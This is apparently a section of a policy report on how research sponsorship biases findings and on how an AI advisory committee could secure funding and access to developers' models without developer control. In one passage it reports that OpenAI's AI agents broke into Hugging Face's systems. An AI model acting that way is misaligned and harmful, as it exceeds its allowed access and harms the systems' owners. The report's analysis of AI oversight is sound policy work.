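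A sponsor can greatly affect findings before any research starts by choosing the question. A developer could fund ten good studies of how people misuse AI agents, all of them correct, and none of whether its own tests miss dangerous behaviour. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between sedentary lifestyles and obesity. The link is real, but it is also convenient for a company that sells sugary drinks. If developers were doing this, the papers they fund would cluster on subjects where no answer could do them much harm, and a reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

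A sponsor can also influence findings by choosing which researchers to fund. Some professors who study AI tests already think the tests work well. If a developer funds those professors and doesn't interfere with their work, they will publish more, win promotion and review other people's papers, even though none of them has changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how this happened in heart research, where drug companies funded only scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Evidence of this kind of influence would be a small group of researchers who receive money year after year and held their views before the first payment.

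Control of the data matters even when the researchers are independent. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Only one trial had academic authors enter the data without the sponsor or its contractor taking part. Technology companies often hold the only copy of the data. Researchers in a data-sharing programme with Facebook waited almost two years for their data. After they had produced several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half the users with identified political preferences. Nothing suggests Facebook did this on purpose. But when a sponsor controls the evidence, one would expect late discoveries like this one and results that nobody outside the company can check.

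A developer can also limit how long outsiders can test a model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

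If a sponsor has a say over publication, its influence can show up as missing papers. Facebook employees published a study showing that hate speech fell substantially after the company changed its platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the company about a measure that failed, although some of its measures presumably have. A sponsor can also ask for a change in a paper's tone without changing its numbers.

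The hope of renewed funding or access could influence researchers even if no contract sets conditions on their findings. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, says it takes no payment from developers. But it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them, NPR reported. If this hope affected findings, criticism would become milder as a grant or access agreement came up for renewal, and researchers who had lost their funding would be blunter than those who still had it. Sponsors do sometimes retaliate by withdrawing money. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at the University of Toronto after the university's law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

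Gratitude could soften findings in the same way, but its effect would continue after the last payment, when the recipient has nothing more to gain. Gratitude is very hard to distinguish from honest agreement, and none of the studies below isolates its effect.

### What drug trials show

Medicine has much better evidence on sponsorship than AI does, because there are thousands of medical trials on similar questions, most with declared funders. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated a review of this evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. The review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

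In a review of drug and medical device studies, those sponsored by the product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable on each measure, we would expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies to report favourable results and 67 to reach favourable conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects, and the confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

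The reviewers found that sponsored studies did as well as others on standard checks for bias, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, kept the assignments concealed, and reported all the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers therefore concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain. It could come from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

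This should worry an AI committee, because its members could find the methods of each developer-funded study sound and still be reading evidence that, taken together, favours developers. They could reduce part of the problem by reading the results before the conclusions. Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83), although this finding comes from only six papers.

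*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of industry-sponsored trials with mixed funding. These were some of the most cited trials in medicine, and trials of successful treatments probably attract more citations, so both percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

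### How tobacco companies steered a whole field

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how cigarette makers used research money after scientists linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who safeguard the public's health. They also set up a research fund, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, with distinguished scientists as advisers. By 1986 the council said it had provided more than $130 million for independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers.

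These figures were accurate, and much of the research was good. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose what to fund, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. They funded research on other possible causes of lung cancer, including pet birds, and basic cancer research that didn't mention tobacco. The funding also gave the companies a reputation for responsibility. In a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. Litigation exposed the motive for the funding only in 1998.

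A committee that reviewed the lung cancer literature in those years would have found plenty of sound research but too little about cigarettes. The council's scientists didn't have to write anything false for this to happen.

Abdalla and Abdalla use the tobacco industry's history to examine technology companies, which also increased their funding of academics when public opinion turned against them and regulation became more likely. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because they have no internal records showing what the technology companies intended and because most people think technology has done more good than harm. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly because readers react badly to it. These limits make the comparison more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence about AI.

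### How much industry money is in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla also searched public information about computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had. Including the professors whose funding is unknown lowers these shares to 29 and 39 percent. The four departments are among the richest in the field, and the data are now six years old.

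More recent studies cover papers instead of people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10 percent of those from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry funding, and about half acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The industry share peaked at 11 percent in 2020. These are low estimates because they count only acknowledged funding and the database lacked NeurIPS, one of the biggest conferences.

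Counting authors' employment gives a higher figure. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots. In 28 percent of them, and in more than a third of those from 2024, at least one author worked for a company. The association that runs the field's main conferences did not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement. Papers usually name authors' employers anyway, but they may not disclose grants or consulting fees.

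Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety researchers fail to disclose industry ties. The nearest evidence comes from social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in leading general science journals and searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They found ties recent enough to disclose under the journals' rules for 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent disclosed any industry tie. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one of these recent ties.

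The true figures are probably higher. The researchers checked the CVs of academics who had edited the articles and found that public records captured only 14 percent of the years in which these academics had company funding. About a third of these editors had a tie to the industry. The researchers estimate that only about one article in five had no author, editor or reviewer with such a tie. This estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who gave their names. Two of the four researchers disclose that they belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft.

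A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of all the years of industry funding and collaboration, which is consistent with companies choosing particular researchers and staying with them. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. The data don't show whether companies steered scientists towards studying user behaviour or supported scientists who already preferred to study it.

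Research topics differ in AI as well. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them, mostly before release, and paid less attention to bias. In a wider set of papers on generative AI, only 4 percent of the companies' work dealt with risks such as misinformation or uses such as medicine and finance. Academics largely neglected these subjects too, with only 6 percent of their work covering them.

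Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and to a belief within the companies that catastrophic risks matter most. The second explanation makes it harder to treat the figures as evidence of bias. A committee on frontier AI would want developers to study how models behave and how to test them. But it would also have to compare those tests with what agents do after release, and the gap would make that hard because developers hold the records of real use and publish little from them.

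Funded papers are also cited more. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median industry-funded paper from 2018 to 2022 had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Better equipment and data could explain much of this gap, but a committee member is still more likely to come across the industry-funded paper.

These studies all measure ties, topics or citations. No study appears to have measured whether developer funding changes the findings of AI safety research. The drug trials and the social media articles give good reason to suspect that it does, but they don't show how large the effect is. To measure it, researchers would need to have funded and unfunded teams test the same model, then ask readers to judge how favourable each report was without knowing who had funded it. That would be difficult for unreleased models, because any team testing one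 depends on the developer for access.

### The Sackler gifts

Donors can also give money directly to an advisory body, rather than to a study or a committee member. Between 2000 and 2017, the National Academy of Sciences accepted donations from the Sackler family, some of whom led Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. The drug helped start an opioid crisis that has killed hundreds of thousands of people. Jillian Sackler's gifts began in 2000 and those of Raymond and Beverly Sackler in 2008, according to High Times' *Owners of OxyContin Maker Paid $19M to Institution That Advises Opioid Policy*. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that the donations totaled roughly $19 million.

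During some of those years the Academies were advising the government on pain and opioids. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine published *Relieving Pain in America*, which estimated that 100 million American adults had chronic pain. The Times reported that the estimate was far too high and gave drug companies a talking point for their sales campaigns. Reports on the opioid epidemic, addiction medicines and prescribing guidelines followed in 2017, 2019 and 2020.

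The Academies replied that no Sackler money had paid for any of the four reports. According to the National Academy of Medicine (2023), federal agencies funded them, and the donations went to a research prize, a series of scientific meetings and other activities unrelated to opioids. It also defended the 2011 estimate, which two economists had calculated from a federal health survey and which agreed with an earlier international study. The institute had found no conflicts among the 19 members of that committee.

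The National Academy of Medicine, the Institute of Medicine's successor, also says on a web page that the Sacklers donated to the National Academy of Sciences, "a separate academy". This is a poor defence of the 2011 report because, according to the same page, the institute was then part of the National Academy of Sciences.

The National Academies' *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) points out that the annual treasurer's reports had listed the gifts. The Progressive (2018) had found at least $14 million in the 2016 accounts. But someone who reads a report on chronic pain is unlikely to also read the treasurer's report. Steinbrook (2023), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, fairly described the donations as not secret but not widely known either.

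The National Academy of Sciences' council froze the remaining money in 2019, two years after the last gift, but did not give it back. Within days of the Times article, more than 75 of the Academies' own members demanded to know why, according to Artdaily's *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*. The group, which included eight Nobel laureates, also asked how the Academies vet committee members, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Members press National Academies on Sackler donations*. The Academies said contracts and the law limited what they could do with the funds. In 2024 the National Academy of Sciences asked a court in Washington to let it remove the family's name and use the money for other scientific and educational work, according to The Culture Newspaper's *National Sciences Academy Asks Court to Strip Sackler Name From Endowment*. The petition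 covered about $30 million, so the funds had presumably grown while the Academies held them.

None of this shows that the gifts changed the text of any report. But when the Times article appeared, the Academies had not publicly reviewed the question, so outsiders could rely only on the institution's own assurances.

The Times also reported that the Academies had appointed people with financial ties to Purdue to their committees. Rules about members can address this if staff apply them, but those rules don't cover gifts to the institution itself, such as the Sacklers' $19 million and the seed companies' money before the crops report. The Academies' governing bodies must decide that a private sponsor is compatible with the institution's independence, but they are presumably also responsible for its budget.

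A developer could pay for a lecture series or a prize at an academy while a committee there wrote about the developer's models. Every committee member could pass the conflict-of-interest check, and some might not know about the gift. The academy leaders who approve the committee's charge and membership would know, and any gratitude or hope of another gift would affect them first. An academy can write rules to restrict such gifts. The National Academy of Medicine's opioid programme, which began in 2018, accepts no money from sponsors whose main financial interest is in making or selling drugs, even though it issues no formal recommendations.

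### The case for taking the money

Sponsors may back work that was already likely to succeed. A drug company has little reason to pay for a large trial unless earlier evidence suggests that the drug works, so sponsored trials should succeed more often even if everyone behaves perfectly. This could explain a good part of the difference in results that Cochrane found. It explains less well why the conclusions of sponsored trials match their results less closely, because a promising drug should lead to good results without leading to conclusions that overstate them.

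Public funders can have a stake in the subject too. The Food and Drug Administration paid for the 2017 opioid report partly to get help with its own method of approving opioids. Companies can also influence public funding. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, tobacco companies worked with politicians on a spending bill that would bar federal money for a scientist who opposed them. Foundations have views of their own, including those that pay for research critical of developers. These are good reasons to want several kinds of sponsor, whose biases at least won't all be the same. But other sponsors' biases don't make a developer's money any less likely to bias findings about whether its own tests work.

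The most practical objection to refusing industry money is that work would be left undone. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of companies' research, but the companies also have very good researchers and data from real use. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who think industry influence is already distorting research on technology, don't want a complete separation. Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer to end or severely limit the financial ties, but admit that critical research is nearly impossible if companies refuse access to their systems.

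The objection is weaker for AI research in general, since public and non-profit funders already support about five times as many conference papers as industry does. It is strong for research on unreleased models and records of real use, because a public grant can't buy access to either unless the developer agrees. A findings committee needs developers' money less than a laboratory does, because its members read and debate evidence, which takes little computing power. They need developers' data and explanations much more than their money.

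## Arranging money and access so that developers do not control the result

A findings committee that takes nothing from developers still has to pay its staff, and its funders may one day stop paying. The table compares five ways to fund independent work on AI. The last column may matter most, because a funder who can't choose a committee's conclusions can still refuse to pay for its next study.

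| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides how to spend it | Who can stop payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing developers' money (METR) | Foundations, individuals and some public bodies | The recipient | Each donor, for its own share |
| Joint funding (Health Effects Institute) | Government and industry, half each | An independent board and its scientific committees | Either side, for its half |
| Pooled grant fund (AI Safety Fund) | Developers and philanthropists | First an intermediary, since 2025 the developers' association | Each donor, once its commitment ends |
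| Compulsory levy | Every company the law covers | Whoever the law names | The legislature |
| Government appropriation (CAISSI) | Taxpayers | The government | The legislature |

### Refusing developers' money

A findings committee could copy the funding rules of METR, the non-profit evaluator. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to employees' gifts if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule seems right because developers' employees often own shares in their employer, and an evaluator that got 40 percent of its income from them would have reason to worry about publishing a report that lowered the share price.

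METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In *Why donate?*, METR says that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. With many donors, METR can survive the loss of any one.

Refusing money can make hiring harder. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, especially given what AI companies pay. This constraint seems to have eased this year. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), donors' support helped it hire researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer.

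METR's ban, as worded on its website, covers employees of frontier companies but not investors in them. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn was funding AI safety work long before Anthropic existed, so it would be unfair to treat his money as Anthropic's, but a tie of this kind embarrassed the UN's AI panel.

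METR also accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. If a developer withdrew the free tokens, METR would have to pay for them or do less work. Funding rules also cannot remove personal ties. METR has disclosed, NPR reported, that it works from a research centre that also hosts developers' staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.

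### Sharing the cost with industry

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies how air pollution affects people's health, has taken industry money since 1980. Car and engine makers provide half of its core budget, and the EPA, which regulates them, provides the other half. An independent board governs the institute. The board's first chair was Archibald Cox, who had investigated President Nixon as the Watergate special prosecutor.

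The institute also separates the people who choose research from the people who judge it. A research committee picks the topics and selects scientists by open competition. A different committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, reviews the finished work and writes a commentary. The institute publishes the commentary with the study, whether or not the results suit the sponsors.

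A dispute in the 1990s tested this arrangement. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA relied on them when it set new limits in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. The institute arranged for an outside team to examine the data under confidentiality protections. The team checked the data against original records, repeated the analysis and tried other statistical methods. In 2000 it reported that the main findings held up. The result supported costly rules, but the carmakers had less room to dismiss it because they had helped pay for the work.

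That case resembles the problem of unreleased AI models because critics wanted to check evidence that its holders couldn't simply publish. An AI institute could let a trusted team examine developers' confidential test records in the same way.

The equal funding shares would be harder to copy. They work well because the two sponsors usually want different answers, so each watches for bias towards the other. The US government and the developers are less clearly opposed in 2026. President Trump has taken an outwardly hands-off approach to AI safety, the Associated Press reported, and he wants American companies to stay dominant. An institute they funded equally could favour the developers without either sponsor objecting. A better second sponsor might be a group that would bear the cost of an AI failure, such as insurers or hospitals.

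### A pooled fund that lost its intermediary

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with an intermediary between the developers and the researchers. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Tallinn and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt committed more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, was to administer the money, advised by a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience.

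Pooling donations weakens the link between a developer and a researcher. A professor who receives a grant from a fund with eight donors isn't indebted to any one of them, and a single donor would find it hard to punish her. But pooling doesn't reduce the influence of interests that the donors share. Developers who contribute to a fund may all prefer research on how to test models to research on whether anyone should build them.

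Before Meridian took over, the donors had also decided that the fund would mainly support new tests of models and new techniques for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An intermediary that only picks the best proposals has much less power than one that also chooses the subject.

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, took over running the fund. It announced new grantees that December, and nothing suggests that it chose them badly. But researchers now apply to a body that the developers created, so critics have to trust the association's internal rules instead of relying on a separate organisation. An intermediary protects a fund only if the donors can't remove it, so the founding agreement of a pooled fund for advisory work should bar them from doing so.

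### A compulsory levy

Developers can't withhold a levy from a committee they dislike, because the law makes them pay. In Britain, for example, gambling companies used to choose how much to give for research and treatment and which charities received it. Since April 2025 they have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the money goes to research through the national research funder, and a company can't withhold its share because it dislikes a study.

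A levy on AI developers could work in the same way, and even a tiny rate would pay for several committees. Every large developer would have to contribute, including the least cooperative ones, which could pay nothing into a voluntary fund.

Companies can still lobby over the rate of a levy and over who spends it. American drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review of new medicines. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and the agency negotiates with the industry before Congress renews it. This gives the companies a regular say in how their regulator works. A levy that funds expert advice should therefore have no expiry date, and the body that spends it shouldn't negotiate with the companies that pay it.

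### Government money and the US testing centre

When a legislature appropriates money for an advisory body, developers pay none of it. But a government can control a body without changing its budget, as CAISSI's troubles this year suggest.

In April the centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired, according to the Associated Press. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The account of the White House's later request for informal reports comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear how much control the White House has over it. But an informal request is hard to challenge, since there may be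 no written order for Congress or a court to examine.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers, but that risk doesn't justify stopping every report. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, but it may also serve OpenAI's interests, since developers face more demands from everyone else when the government tester is weak.

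A National Academies committee funded with the same money would have more protection, because section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act rules out federal control and requires publication. Nothing in the Associated Press account suggests that CAISSI has comparable protection. Congress could give it some by fixing the director's term, funding CAISSI for several years at a time and requiring publication by a set date.

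### A scholarly host

An advisory group can also gain independence by being based at a university or research institute. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has been based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton since September. It advises AI companies rather than governments, but its members had to solve the same problem of working with a developer without belonging to it.

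OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised its own mathematicians. The company wanted advice on how to tell the field about the results. According to the group, OpenAI approached some of the present members about setting up an external advisory board, and they chose, with OpenAI's agreement, to create an independent group and invite others. The nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, accept no payment. They publish their recommendations and offer them to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics.

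Hairer (2026), one of the members, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that only the nine members take part in their conversations, and that the institute supplies IT, legal and communications support. Apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements", which presumably cover results they see early, the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult. Early access is useful because the group has to advise on a release before it happens, but it also means that for a while the members know things their colleagues can't check.

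The group's weak point is how its members were selected. Hairer stresses that OpenAI contacted only some of them, but those members helped choose the others, so OpenAI's first choices may still have influenced who joined. He concedes that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians. The group's account of its formation does not mention any equivalent of the Academies' 20-day public comment period on a committee's members. Replying to Hairer's article, the mathematician Jerome Buzzi doubted that the exercise was worth anyone's time, arguing that AI companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet scholarly standards if they had cared about those standards.

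Hairer replied that mathematicians who refuse to say how companies should behave can hardly complain later about how those companies behave. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI present mathematicians as out of touch. He expected companies to present the group's advice in their own favour, or to ignore it.

AGMAI's first advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), appeared eight days after OpenAI's announcement and drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies publish such results anyway, the group wants them to name the model, release the prompts and say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. It also wants the companies to fund efforts to understand the results, and existing non-profits with established procedures to decide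 who gets the money. This resembles the AI Safety Fund's original design, except that the companies would have no part in those decisions.

A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, following some of the advice. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it gave statistics on the about 4,000 problems attempted, estimates of computing costs and summaries of some of the model's reasoning. It withheld the prompts and the model's name, and it had plainly not stopped testing. OpenAI also told readers that it had consulted AGMAI, though the group had not endorsed the results.

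The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* carried a protest from the Association for Human Mathematics, which said that OpenAI had overlooked the central premise of the group's position. The association's members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so it would probably have objected to any release, but it was right on this point. A company that takes advice voluntarily can turn to different advisers next time, as OpenAI did in late October. It announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of physics, and left a separate "shepherding committee" of five physicists to decide what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the 1,147-page proof remained secret in the meantime.

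AGMAI has been free to speak but has had only limited influence on what OpenAI does. That arrangement would suit a findings committee fairly well, because its job is to report what is true and others decide what to do about it. But a committee that relies on a host institution for its independence also depends on the host's donors, as the Sackler gifts to the National Academy of Sciences showed.

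### Access at OpenAI, from August to November

Even evaluators who take no money from developers depend on them for access to unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. OpenAI's agreements with outsiders this year show which terms matter.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones, they had two days on site at first, and two further invitations brought the total to six. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that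 these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six days was too little time, so OpenAI's terms weakened the report even if it censored nothing.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces many of the terms.

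The new assessors have much more time than the August team had. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 on site for the August team. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance the employees whom Apollo's assessors may interview, and the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that no assessor will see the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem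 with external testing* (2025) had given a similar reason for inviting outsiders, saying that their assessments "protect against blind spots".

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule can help prevent errors, since an employee's informal remark may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of anything that only its employees know. Apollo may still say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

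Employees may be cautious anyway. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately with outside collaborators. All three criticised the November terms for making it easy to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's promise and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three are in dispute with their former employer, but they know better than most outsiders what it could hide.

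Mother Jones reported that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could be broad, because OpenAI's main asset is knowing how to train models. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those could be the ones that matter most.

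The agreements also limit which questions get investigated. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It may set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed, which was a broad survey that included internal incidents. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

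Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. It will help monitor and debug training, and its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, thezvi writes, citing The Information. Goodfire reportedly refused, which counts in favour of its independence. But it might receive another such offer, and it ought to disclose that interest in its reports.

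### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. In its announcement, OpenAI presents the rules as balancing deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

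Some of the reasons for limiting what assessors disclose are persuasive. Reporting a weakness before it is fixed could help attackers. Assessors also work with several rival developers, and a careless remark could reveal one company's secrets to another. To reduce that risk, METR uses six levels of confidentiality, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

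These reasons justify secure rooms, short delays and strict secrecy about technical details, but not letting the company choose the witnesses. An employee who tells an assessor that managers ignored a warning reveals no trade secret, and the assessor must already protect any secret the employee does reveal.

Broad access doesn't guarantee independence either. Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, employee-like access. But another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to sell its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. METR takes no money from OpenAI, but it has less access there than it asked for. An advisory body should try to get the kind of access Accenture was promised without taking money from the developer.

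### The terms an advisory body would need

A committee should negotiate the right to publish first, because its other rights are of little use if it can't report what it finds. Developers have so far granted this right unevenly. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude were under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR said that for this year's Frontier Risk Report, its first, four developers could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but "had no editorial control". Yet METR (2026) noted in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

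A findings committee shouldn't accept the June arrangement. The Academies don't let a sponsor see a report before they approve it, and a developer under study should get no more access than a sponsor. The developer could receive only the passages that contain its confidential information, without the conclusions, and have perhaps 30 days to object. If the report describes a dangerous weakness, the committee could agree to a longer, fixed delay.

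Even a power to remove evidence can damage a finding, because a conclusion without its evidence looks like an opinion. Apollo's right to explain how removals affect its conclusions is therefore worth copying. The committee should also add a neutral person, acceptable to both sides, who can see the disputed material and decide whether it is confidential. OpenAI's November protocols have a section on dispute resolution, so this idea should not surprise developers.

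Any employee of the developer should be able to speak to the committee without telling a manager, and the developer should promise in writing not to punish anyone for it. The committee would still have to check what they said. It could ask the developer to respond by a deadline and print the response, or note that there was none, without giving the developer a veto.

The committee also needs to decide which records are relevant to its charge, and the developer should list anything it withholds and say why. Access should continue until the report is published, so that a developer that dislikes the committee's questions cannot end it early. The terms should be the same for every developer. If one opens its incident records and another provides only a slide show, the first will look more dangerous only because the committee could see more.

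These terms are hard to reconcile with the National Academies' open evidence sessions. A committee of twelve professors can't jointly sign a finding if only three of them have seen the evidence. One solution is to put all twelve under the same confidentiality rules. Another is to have the three write a separate technical report, which the other nine can question before deciding how much weight to give it. The second seems more practical, and it leaves most of the committee free to speak in public.

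Developers have little reason to accept all of this voluntarily. NPR reported that no current law requires third-party evaluation and that the EU's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. Kokotajlo wants laws that require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Until a legislature passes such laws, a committee's best leverage is to publish the terms it asked for and name the developers that refused them.

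## How the public scientific panels on AI are built

The two best-known public scientific panels on AI, the team behind the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel, have no legal right to developers' records, so they assess what others have published. A third, the European Union's scientific panel, can also ask a regulator to demand information from a developer. The panels differ most in the role they give developers' employees. Companies comment on a draft of the International AI Safety Report, while some of their employees are full members of the UN panel. The EU excludes them from its panel but gives industry seats on a separate body.

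### The International AI Safety Report

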